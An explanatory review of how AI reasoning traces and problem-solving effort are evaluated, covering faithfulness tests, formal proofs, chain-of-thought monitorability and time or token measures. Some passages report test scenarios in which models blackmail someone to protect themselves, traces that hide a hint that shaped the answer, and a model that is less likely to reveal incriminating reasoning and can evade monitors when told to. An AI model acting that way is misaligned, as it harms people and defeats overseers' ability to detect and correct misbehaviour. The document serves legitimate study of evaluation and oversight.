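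Research problems often have no reference solution. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) show a candidate solution to a model and measure how well the model then solves related problems with known answers, instead of grading the candidate's steps directly. The idea is that a correct method will also work on the related problems. One wrong candidate follows the right argument until it confuses two quantities, and gets 170 instead of 11,504. The same confusion would lead to a wrong answer on a related problem. With GPT-OSS-120B as the solver, this approach ranked a correct solution first 76% of the time, compared with 67% when the same model acted as a judge. It requires experts to write the related problems, and a wrong solution can still contain a useful method.

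### Rating the qualities of a trace

Instead of marking steps, a judge can rate the trace as a whole on several qualities. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, use four, each rated from 1 to 5. Faithfulness here means internal consistency without unexplained leaps, and coherence means that the steps flow from one to the next. Utility means that each step helps and its calculations are right, and factuality means that the statements are true and fit the problem. If $s_d$ is the rating for quality $d$, the reasoning score is

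$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{d}\frac{s_d-1}{4}$$

which runs from 0 to 1. One of their examples is a small DeepSeek model's attempt to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. The model first found a factor of 4 and an answer of 15, then doubted itself, factorised both numbers, got 12, and checked this repeatedly before answering 23. The answer is right, but the trace received 2 for every quality and so scored 0.25. That seems harsh, since the model caught its own mistake and confirmed the correction by another method, but the rubric deducts points for contradictions and repetition.

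The researchers average this score over a sample of the model's most confident traces, because real systems often generate several outputs and use the one the model is surest of. They generate 16 traces per problem and estimate the model's confidence in each one from the average probability it gave to its least likely tokens. They then pool the traces from the whole benchmark, keep the most confident 10% and have GPT-4o-mini rate a random 50 of those. The average rating, reported on a scale of 0 to 100, is the Filtered Reasoning Score.

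To validate the judge, ten people rated 500 traces without seeing its ratings. The judge was within one point of them 78% of the time, and the rank correlation was 0.73. The correlation is better evidence, because a judge that always answered 3 on the five-point scale would be within one point of every rating except 1 and 5. Each trace had only one human rater, so the study couldn't measure how well people agree with each other. The correlation also may not hold for other material. Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, deliberately damaged traces about political fact-checking to different degrees. Their judge model's scores barely tracked the damage, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.05, and their own metric reached only 0.24 to 0.29.

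The Filtered Reasoning Score distinguishes models that have similar accuracy. Pathak and colleagues tested nine open models on six benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of competition questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both solved 63.6% of the problems, but DeepSeek scored 94.0 for reasoning and Qwen scored 77.5. Across all six benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning were within a point of each other in accuracy but almost 19 points apart in reasoning.

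Much of that last gap comes from the filter. When the researchers kept the most confident half of the traces instead of the top 10%, the gap shrank from 18.8 points to 4.2. Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces often contained a short, correct solution followed by repeated text. Repetition is easy to predict, so it raises the confidence estimate, but it also lowers the ratings. It is a real defect in a product, but it doesn't show that the model is weak at mathematics.

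The score is therefore a better guide to which outputs to trust than to what a model can solve. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and an accuracy of 42.9% ranked second of the nine on reasoning, while the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-7B, ranked seventh on reasoning. The score has some predictive value for systems that select outputs by confidence. It correlated at 0.49 with how much better a model's most confident traces were than random ones, and at 0.37 when a judge from another company measured the improvement. Accuracy didn't significantly predict the improvement.

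It is less clear that the four ratings measure reasoning quality in general. Faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with each other at 0.90 or more, so the judge was in effect rating two qualities rather than four. When the researchers scored the same traces with a process reward model, its scores had almost no correlation with the judge's (0.15) until they applied the confidence filter, which raised the correlation to 0.78. Two methods meant to grade reasoning can evidently score most traces differently, so evaluators should report which method they used and not just "reasoning quality".

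### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians and models write formal proofs in languages such as Lean, which are precise enough for a program to check. Each step has to follow from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The program rejects the proof if any step doesn't, which gives the all-or-nothing step score without the judge's mistakes. Lean would reject step 4 of the solution above, and it would accept the one-line argument about squares once someone had written it out formally.

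People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. If a translator leaves out a condition, Lean may correctly verify a proof of a different theorem. Lean's check is also all-or-nothing, so an incomplete proof gets no credit.

Formal proof used to be much harder for models than ordinary written mathematics. When the IneqMath team translated their problems into Lean in 2025, the best specialised model proved only 14.0% of them in 32 attempts at each. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle produced a Lean proof that settled Erdős problem 728, an open question about when certain products of factorials divide others. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), by Nat Sothanaphan, translates that proof into ordinary mathematics so that more people can read it.

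Lean had already settled whether the proof was correct, but a formal proof can consist of many small steps with no indication of which ones contain the idea. The Fields Medallists' declaration was mainly about a separate question, whether anyone understands the proof. The check also doesn't show how a system found the proof. A new idea, an argument adapted from an old paper and a search through thousands of failed attempts could all produce the same Lean file. An evaluator would need the search logs, including the failed attempts, to tell them apart.

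## Testing whether written reasoning produced the answer

A model that recognises a published problem might recall the answer and then write a valid derivation. Every step would get full marks even though the derivation didn't produce the answer. Researchers usually call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. The Filtered Reasoning Score uses "faithful" to mean internally consistent, so a derivation written after the model recalled the answer can also count as faithful.

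Many process scores, such as marks for complete proofs and path scores based on tool calls, don't depend on faithfulness. Faithfulness matters when an evaluator uses the trace to explain an answer or to predict how the model will do on new problems. For example, if a trace lists a patient's symptoms and then gives the right diagnosis, it is a reason to expect success on unpublished cases only if the model used those symptoms to reach the diagnosis. Log analysis also depends on faithfulness. An evaluator can check any leaked answer that a trace mentions, but the lack of a mention is evidence that there was no leak only if the model would have written about one.

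### Four tests on one short trace

Suppose a school buys 15 boxes of 24 pens and loses 40 pens, and a model has to say how many are left. It writes:

1. 15 boxes of 24 pens make 360 pens.
2. 360 minus the 40 lost pens is 320.
3. As a check, 10 boxes hold 240 pens and 5 boxes hold 120, which again makes 360, and 360 minus 40 is 320.

It then answers 320. Evaluators can test how far the answer depends on this text in four ways:

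- Delete one step. The evaluator gives the model the question and the remaining steps, asks for the answer, and repeats this for every step. Necessity is the share of deletions that change the answer. Here it would probably be 0, because at least one remaining step always contains 320.
- Keep only one step. The model gets the question and a single step. Sufficiency is the share of steps that lead to the original answer on their own. Steps 2 and 3 state the answer and step 1 leaves only a subtraction, so sufficiency would probably be 100%.
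- Stop early. The evaluator cuts the trace after step 1, then after step 2, and so on, and each time makes the model answer at once. If the model can do the subtraction without writing it down, it will answer 320 after step 1.
- Read the answer's probability. The evaluator cuts the trace in the same places and records the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Suppose this is 0.10 before any reasoning, then 0.80, 0.97 and 0.98 after the three steps. The largest rise, 0.70, comes with step 1. This test requires access to the model's output probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

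### What the tests found in 2026

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 leading models on up to six tasks each: the sentiment of reviews, school mathematics, news topics, medicine, common sense and science. They asked the models to reason step by step, split the responses into sentences, and combined two of the tests into one score:

$$\text{SLRC} = \text{Necessity} \times (1 - \text{Sufficiency})$$

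Step-level reasoning capacity (SLRC) is 1 if every step is necessary and none is enough alone, and 0 if no deletion changes the answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of 486 medical questions correctly, and deleting a single step of its written reasoning changed its answer in only 1.7% of tests. That 1.7% is a share of steps, and responses averaged about six steps, so as many as one question in ten could have had a step whose deletion changed the answer.

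| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, mathematics | Sufficiency, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude from results like those in the last two rows that models use their written steps if developers have trained them on reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. But o4-mini's figures look wrong. A review has only two possible labels, so a model answering at random would match its earlier answer about half the time. Given the full review and one step, o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time. Just shuffling its sentences changed its answer in 91% of tests. Most likely, many responses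 contained no answer that the scoring program could read, and the program counted them as changed answers. The researchers had already fixed a similar fault in the program that extracts news topics, which lowered Claude Opus's necessity on that task from 73% to 3.5%.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results for the DeepSeek-R1 family. The study tested four open-weight models on mathematics, using only traces that ended in a right answer. On the same school benchmark, none of 698 deletions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer. For a 7-billion-parameter version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, 4.4% of deletions changed the answer. The 91% in the table is for a 32-billion-parameter version. Model size is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so at least one of the procedures probably distorts the result.

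On the competition problems of MATH-500, deleting a single reasoning step changed a right answer in only 80 of 8,507 cases. DeepSeek-R1 accounted for 62 of these, or 8.3% of its steps, and the share was 0.5% or less for each of the other three models. In every model, therefore, more than 90% of steps could be deleted individually without changing a right answer.

Zhai and colleagues also stopped the models early. If a trace has $N$ steps and $k^\star$ is the first step after which the forced answer is right, its redundancy is

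$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^\star}{N}$$

The pen trace would score $1 - 1/3$, or 67%. The models' averages on the two benchmarks ranged from 61% to 93%, and in six of the eight combinations the median trace needed only its first step. But the count starts at step 1, so a problem that the model could solve with no written reasoning is also counted as needing one step. One trace, about seating people around a table, ran to 141 steps. The first step was enough for a right answer even though it only set up the calculation, so the model must have done the rest of the calculation without writing it down.

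A comparison with another model supports this explanation. The measured redundancy of Qwen3-30B's traces on MATH-500 was 91% when Qwen3-30B answered from the shortened traces itself, but only 31% when GPT-4o-mini answered from the same ones. If the shortened traces had contained the answers, GPT-4o-mini should have found more of them.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, removed the easy cases first. They dropped traces if the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or if reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. If $p_i$ is the probability of the model's answer after step $i$, the commitment boundary is the step with the largest rise:

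$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

They tested three open-weight models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. Depending on the benchmark, Google's gemma-4-26B typically reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Confidence tended to rise suddenly rather than gradually. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

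The researchers then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept the answer in 95%. The comparison is uneven because the model still had the intact earlier reasoning in the second case, but the drop to 61% is good evidence that the model was using what it had written before the boundary.

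Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer. Much of it is rechecking. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, so the test can make it look useless even if it would have caught a mistake. An evaluator could test whether the checking works by planting an error before it and seeing whether the model corrects the error.

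### Why a step can be dispensable

A dispensable step may be decorative, meaning that it never affected the answer, but it may also be dispensable because another step contains the same result. Suppose the model in the pen example can't do any arithmetic without writing it down. If the evaluator deletes step 2, the model copies 320 from step 3, and if the evaluator deletes step 3, it copies 320 from step 2. It can't get past 360 only if both are deleted. Necessity and SLRC are therefore both 0, although the model could not have answered without its written reasoning.

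Deleting step 1 changes nothing either, but the model needed the 360 from that step to write step 2. Deletion tests whether the model still needs a step once the later text exists, not whether it needed the step to write that text. Zhai and colleagues make this distinction and say their measure covers only the first question.

Redundancy can explain very low necessity, because two routes to an answer are enough to bring necessity down to zero, as in the pen example. Basu and Chakraborty argue that it can't. They reason that if $k$ independent routes lead to the answer, necessity is at most $1/k$, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% on reviews would imply at least 1,000 routes. But their bound implies at most 1,000 routes, since it limits $k$ to no more than 1 divided by necessity.

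A model may also work out the deleted step again. In all these tests the model could see the question, so to classify a review it only had to read the review. Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2 classified reviews at least as accurately without written reasoning as with it, so their written steps may well have contributed nothing to those answers. In mathematics, deleting a step changed DeepSeek-V3.2's answer only 3.6% of the time, but written reasoning raised its accuracy by 55 percentage points, so the reasoning as a whole mattered.

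An evaluator therefore needs a comparison with no reasoning at all, and should delete steps together as well as individually. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) did both with five open-weight models in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They kept only mathematics problems that a model usually got wrong without reasoning, and found the shortest opening part of each trace that was enough for a right answer. They then removed steps one after another, without putting any back, as long as the model still answered correctly. On average, 18% to 31% of that opening part remained, so the models needed some of the steps even if almost any one could be removed alone.

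Reading a trace is a poor way to find out which steps are important. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted steps into important and removable ones and was right at most 60% of the time. Half the steps were of each kind, so guessing would give 50%. A small classifier that used the reasoning model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) was right at least 80% of the time. The method that produced the labels also used the model's internals, which could favour the classifier, though the researchers ran a control with other labels.

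### Regenerating the text instead of cutting it

Cutting out a sentence can leave a text that the model would never have written, and the model may bring the same idea back later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) keep the trace up to a chosen point and have the model write the rest again many times. They compare how often each outcome occurs with and without the idea. If the idea keeps coming back, they intervene again, and they define its resilience as the number of interventions needed to remove it.

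They applied this to a test scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. The traces contained sentences that look like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences disappeared for good after about one to four interventions, and removing them hardly changed how often the four models chose blackmail. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect. An evaluator who accepted the stated motive would probably have misidentified the cause.

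Traces can also omit a cause of the answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and pasted increasingly long parts of each trace after the question. The longer the part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The written reasoning did help to produce the answer, but it left out the hint that had influenced the reasoning. A trace like this could do well on a necessity test without revealing the hint's influence.

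### What people say about their own thinking

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people, which Jacqueline Leighton describes in a chapter of Ercikan and Pellegrino's book. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that when people explain their responses, they mostly offer their own theories about those responses. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that the accuracy of verbal reports depends on how researchers collect them. They cited a card-sorting study in which people's stated rules had seemed unrelated to how they sorted. The participants had misunderstood the rules, and after a clarification they described the rule correctly in all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

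Ericsson and Simon's method has people think aloud while they solve a problem. The researcher says almost nothing except "keep talking", because asking for explanations would prompt people to theorize about their own thinking. A report given afterwards, such as "I set up an equation and solved it", is a summary from memory and may not match what the person did. The tasks should be moderately difficult, since such tasks tend to involve deliberate thinking that people can put into words. The researcher writes down the expected steps in advance and compares them with what people say.

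A reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud because the model writes it before answering, while the explanation in its final response is more like a report given afterwards. Some of the rules for interpreting such reports from people seem to carry over to models. When Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, the average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but necessity barely changed, from 14.1% to 15.4%. Short reviews are also probably too easy to reveal much about how a model reasons when a task requires it.

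The analogy has limits. Everything a model writes becomes input for what it writes next, so a trace can help produce the answer, as notes on scratch paper can for a person. Evaluators can also change a trace and rerun the model from that point, which psychologists cannot do with a person's thoughts.

### What evaluators can see of leading models' reasoning

Outside evaluators often can't run these tests on the strongest models, because developers withhold the raw traces. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons. Competitors could train their own models on the traces, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final response leaves out. Some evaluators do get access, such as METR, which received the raw traces of internal models from several developers under agreed terms. Davies and Bearman want developers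 to make such access generally available to qualified outsiders.

They also recommend a set of faithfulness tests instead of a single score, because a trace can mislead in different ways:

- The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. Evaluators can give it a hint that changes its answer and check whether the trace mentions the hint.
- Writing may help the model compute the answer even though the words don't describe the computation. Evaluators can alter or delete steps and see whether performance falls as expected.
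- The exact wording may carry hidden information. Evaluators can paraphrase the trace and see whether performance falls.

By mid-October 2026, neither OpenAI, Anthropic nor Google DeepMind reported a full set of such tests.

The explanation in the final response can't replace the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which they followed one. Words related to the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, only in the response in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The 55.4% may be too high, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which can easily appear in a long trace for other reasons. But the gap was extreme for some models. GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times, and none of those responses contained a related word.

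Even raw traces may be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Davies and Bearman quote the card as describing "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, or how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the trace. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to, but has seen no sign of the model hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text. Google DeepMind likewise says that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, but that the traces remain legible and informative.

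Another of the card's findings may matter more for capability evaluations. Davies and Bearman report that Astra can complete a much larger set of tasks without any written reasoning. On those tasks it can probably work out a deleted step again, so a deletion test would reveal little about how it normally gets the answer. An evaluator should therefore first measure the model's accuracy with written reasoning switched off, if the developer allows that. The trace is worth testing as evidence of how the model reached its answers on tasks where accuracy drops sharply. On other tasks, graders can still score the trace as an explanation, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached the answer.

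## Measuring time to a solution

An outcome score gives the same credit to a model that solves a problem in two minutes and one that needs two hours. To compare effort as well, an evaluator has to choose what to measure, and different measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

| Measure | What it counts | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Minutes or hours from start to finish | Server load, hardware, slow tools, the number of agents working in parallel |
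| Tokens written | The text a model generates, including its reasoning | Hidden reasoning, repetition, different ways of dividing words into tokens |
| Actions | Tool calls, or moves in a game | One script can do the work of fifty separate commands |
| Computing cost | The money spent on the run | Price changes, discounts, the choice of provider |
| Agent-hours | The hours each agent ran, added together | Idle agents and duplicated work |

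Elapsed time matters to a waiting customer, but it is a poor measure of effort. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, which tested six systems on surgery questions, reports a median response time of 0.2 seconds for GPT-4o and 2.1 seconds for o3. These times could be longer on a busy server or shorter on faster chips.

Counting tokens avoids that problem, which is why researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used token counts to compare models' effort with people's, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. But an outside evaluator can count hidden reasoning only if the developer reports its length. A token from a large model also takes more computation than one from a small model. And some tokens contribute little to the answer, as when a model keeps rechecking a result it has already settled on.

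Counting actions works best when every system has the same small set of moves, as in ARC-AGI-3. Cost partly accounts for model size, but it depends heavily on settings. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that in one choice experiment, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low reasoning effort as at minimal, and roughly 100 times as much at medium as at minimal. A cost for GPT-5 therefore means little without the effort setting, and the evaluator should also record the provider and date.

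### The effort behind the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives enough detail to measure the effort in several ways. The successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, and it found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 ran throughout, the effort was

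$$10{,}000 \times 88 = 880{,}000 \text{ agent-hours}$$

One agent running day and night would need about 100 years to put in that many hours.

This figure is an upper bound, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run. It did so after a smaller group had spent about 50 hours settling a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. If the two efforts started together, the full 10,000 agents could have worked on Navier–Stokes for only about 38 hours. That would be 380,000 agent-hours, or 43 years, plus whatever the original Navier–Stokes agents did before the others joined. The agent count, "on the order of 10,000", is also approximate.

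Comparing the Euler and Navier–Stokes results shows how much the choice of measure matters. Nearly 100 agents worked on Euler for 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. Navier–Stokes took less than twice as much clock time but up to 176 times as many agent-hours. The comparison is imperfect because the Navier–Stokes agents started with the Euler solution.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion across all the problems they attempted. The 300 billion total is closer to the effort of trying a list of famous problems and solving some of them. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The model was internal and had no public price, but at a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, 130 billion tokens would cost $1.3 million,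 and at $30 the same work would cost $3.9 million.

None of these figures includes the work of OpenAI's staff, who wrote the prompts, moved the agents and had useful findings from each group passed to the others. The 88 hours also exclude the 17 hours GPT-6 Astra took to write and check the proof in Lean. A century of agent-hours doesn't imply that one agent could have found the proof in a century. A lone agent wouldn't have duplicated other agents' work, but it might have spent the whole time on an approach that didn't work.

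### METR's time horizon measures human time

METR's time horizon is also given in hours, but these are the hours a skilled person needs to complete a task. An agent's 50% time horizon can therefore be two hours whether it finishes each task in five minutes or five days. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure to express AI capabilities in human terms.

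METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates an agent's time horizon. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. The professionals lack background knowledge of the project, so they probably take longer than someone who does that job every day.

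An agent with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Evaluators might prefer a horizon at 99% reliability, but a few faulty tasks would make the estimate useless. METR (2026) points out that if faults capped every model's success rate at 98%, the estimated 99% horizon would be zero for all of them.

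METR does not publish how long the agents themselves take, because that varies greatly with the provider and the setup. It says only that the agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

The Navier–Stokes run can't be placed on this scale, because the method needs the time a person took to finish the task, and nobody had finished this one. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, but those are calendar years rather than working hours, and the closeness to a century of agent-hours is a coincidence. METR also wouldn't count a large amount of work as a long task if it can easily be divided. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A proof search doesn't divide so neatly, but 10,000 agents exploring different approaches are partly doing many shorter tasks at once.

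### Speed against accuracy

People make more mistakes when they hurry. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off, and it holds for one person working on one task. *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving* (Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues, 2014) explains that the trade-off doesn't imply that slower people are more accurate than faster ones. An expert can be both faster and more accurate than a beginner, even though each would be more accurate with more time.

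A model's reasoning effort or token limit can create a similar trade-off. The following success rates are invented:

| Token limit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60% | 45% |
| 20,000 | 65% | 80% |

An evaluator who tested only at 2,000 tokens would conclude that A is more capable, and one who tested only at 20,000 would conclude that B is. Average times can mislead in the same way. If A averages one minute and B averages four, A may be more efficient, or its settings may just make it stop early. The evaluator should either give both models the same budget and compare their accuracy, or find settings where they are equally accurate and compare their effort. Testing at several budgets allows both comparisons.

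More reasoning effort doesn't always make a model more accurate. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) cites research by Vankov and colleagues in which it made little difference to accuracy on five of six tasks. An evaluator who tests a model at only one effort setting can't tell whether its accuracy depends on effort.

### When slowness becomes failure

Suppose two agents can both solve the same ten tasks. The first needs 1,000 tokens for the easiest, 2,000 for the next, and so on up to 10,000. The second needs twice as many for each. With a limit of 10,000 tokens per task, the first agent scores 10 out of 10 and the second scores 5. With a limit of 20,000, both score 10.

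The score of 5 is accurate as a measure of what the agent can do with 10,000 tokens, but far too low as a measure of whether it can solve the tasks at all. Running out of tokens probably also explains Gemini 2.5 Pro's low first score on IneqMath.

Educational testers distinguish a speed test, where the time limit determines how well people do, from a power test, where people have as long as they need. *A logistic model for time limit tests* (1992) notes that most real tests fall in between, and that how much speed matters depends on the time limit. Most benchmarks with token limits are probably in between too, and the same limit may hardly affect one model but cut off another on half its tasks. Evaluators can check for this by reporting how many runs ended at the limit. METR checks whether a model had enough tokens before finalising its time horizon.

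Testers also have to decide how to score questions that people didn't reach. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, list ignoring them and marking them wrong among the common options. Ignoring them favours people who work slowly and carefully, since they lose nothing for the questions they didn't reach, while marking them wrong favours people who hurry. Testers face the same choice when several tasks share one token budget and an agent uses it all on the first few. The fairest solution for a capability claim is usually to raise the limit and rerun the unfinished tasks, which is much easier with a model than with a person.

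### What extra time means for people

Longer times go with better results on some tasks and worse results on others. In the German field test of PIAAC, the survey of adult skills, Goldhammer and colleagues studied 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 who did reading tasks and 18 problem-solving tasks, such as finding websites that met several criteria. The researchers estimated how the log-odds of a right answer changed with the logarithm of the time spent. The effect was −0.61 in reading, where right answers tended to be quicker than wrong ones, and +0.56 in problem solving, where they tended to be slower.

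They attribute this to how much of the work a person can do automatically. A practised reader recognises words without effort, so taking a long time on an easy text is a sign of difficulty. Comparing search results against several criteria requires deliberate work, and people who rush it miss things.

Their results within each subject fit this explanation. The easier the reading task, the more strongly quick answers went with success. The effect of spending longer was −1.90 for a good reader on an easy text, but slightly positive, at +0.55, for a poor reader on a hard text. In problem solving, extra time went with success most strongly on the hardest tasks and for the weakest participants. The extra time may not have caused the success, because people chose how long to spend, and those who knew how to solve a problem had more reason to keep going than those who were lost.

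An evaluator therefore can't give a fixed bonus for speed, or for taking time, across a benchmark that mixes routine and difficult tasks.

### Rapid guesses

Test takers sometimes answer too quickly to have read the question. In 2005, Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong used such answers to measure effort. They set a minimum time for each item and calculated the share of items on which a person took at least that long. Someone who answers 6 of 40 items too quickly has an effort score of 34/40, or 0.85. Rapid guesses tend to cluster at the end of tests that matter to the people taking them, when time is running out, and are more scattered in tests with no consequences.

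There is no exact equivalent for a model. A response time of 0.2 seconds would expose a person as guessing on a surgery question, but it is normal for GPT-4o. A model also processes the whole question before it writes anything, so it can't skip the reading as a bored student can. Three kinds of behaviour come closer:

- A model runs out of tokens and has to answer before finishing its reasoning. This resembles the student who fills in the last ten answers in the final minute.
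- A model that usually reasons at length answers after a line or two.
- An agent submits a result without opening a file that it needed.

In the last case the log is fairly conclusive, provided the agent couldn't have got the information elsewhere. A short reasoning trace is much weaker evidence, because the model may already know the answer. The evaluator can apply the test that Goldhammer and Zehner suggested for people and check whether the fast answers are right only about as often as guesses. With four options per question, the model is probably guessing if the shortest tenth of its traces lead to right answers 27% of the time, but not if they do so 85% of the time. Rerunning the questions with more reasoning would then show whether the model guessed because it stopped early or because it didn't know the answer.

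A model may also guess after writing thousands of words without finding a solution, and no minimum time would catch such a guess.

### Signed residual time

The signed residual time rule combines speed and accuracy in a single score. Maris and van der Maas (2012), in *Speed-accuracy response models*, start from this rule and derive a statistical model from it. If $d$ is the time limit, $T$ is the time taken, and $X$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

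$$S = (2X-1)(d-T)$$

One scoring rule gives a right answer one point for each second left before the time limit and takes away the same number for a wrong answer. Math Garden, an online arithmetic practice system for children, uses this rule with a limit of 20 seconds. An answer after 5 seconds gains or loses 15 points, and an answer after 18 seconds gains or loses 2.

Suppose two children each answer ten questions. The first takes 5 seconds per question and gets seven right, scoring $7 \times 15 - 3 \times 15 = 60$. The second takes 10 seconds per question and gets nine right, scoring $9 \times 10 - 1 \times 10 = 80$, so the slower child wins. If the faster child had got eight right, they would have scored 90 and won.

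The rule discourages guessing. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is $(2p-1)(d-T)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. Someone who guesses after one second on a question with four options loses 9.5 points on average, while someone who lets the time run out scores zero.

The statistical model has a neat connection with the two-parameter model from educational testing. If the response times are left out and only right and wrong answers remain, the chance of a right answer is

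$$P(X=1 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is ability and $b$ is difficulty. The time limit has taken the place of the discrimination parameter. If ability exceeds difficulty by 0.05, the chance of a right answer is 62% with a limit of 10 seconds and 73% with a limit of 20. A longer limit therefore makes the question better at separating strong and weak test takers.

The model also predicts that right answers will be faster than wrong ones when the question is easy for the person, and slower when it is too hard. The PIAAC results show a similar pattern, although those participants were not working under this rule.

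The scoring rule only works properly if people know about it, so Math Garden shows children a pile of coins that shrinks as time passes. Even so, *Accounting for individual differences in speed* (Tijmstra and Bolsinova, 2021) found that children differed in speed more consistently than the model allows. In 3,099 children's answers to 31 multiplication questions, a statistic for how closely response times on different questions were related was 10.26, while the model predicted between 2.42 and 2.76. Some children were evidently quick or slow on most questions for reasons other than ability, perhaps because some are more cautious. A cautious child gets a lower score than an equally able child who answers at the best speed under the rule. The paper therefore adds a separate speed parameter.

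This problem would be worse if evaluators used the rule for AI models. A model's effort setting works somewhat like caution, but the evaluator or developer usually chooses it, so a model at high effort would lose points for a decision it didn't make. To apply the rule fairly, an evaluator would have to measure time in tokens, tell the model the rule and how many tokens remain in its budget, and let it decide when to stop. Even then, the score would support a claim about fluent routine work better than one about solving hard problems, where a slow right answer may be as good as a fast one.

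### Do models slow down where people do?

Models tend to write more on problems that take people longer. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared the number of reasoning tokens with human response times. In the published version, which MIT News describes, people and models worked on seven types of problem. Within each type, the problems that took people longer also took models more tokens. The pattern also held across types, with arithmetic taking the least time and the fewest tokens, and ARC the most of both. In ARC puzzles, the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

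The match between reasoning length and human times doesn't seem to depend on how much effort the evaluator requests. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two open-weight OpenAI models at three effort levels and found that the setting did not change how close the match was.

This is useful evidence that reasoning length reflects difficulty, but the relation is modest for individual ARC puzzles. Wang reanalysed the data and found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 between trace length and human time across the 400 puzzles for five reasoning models.

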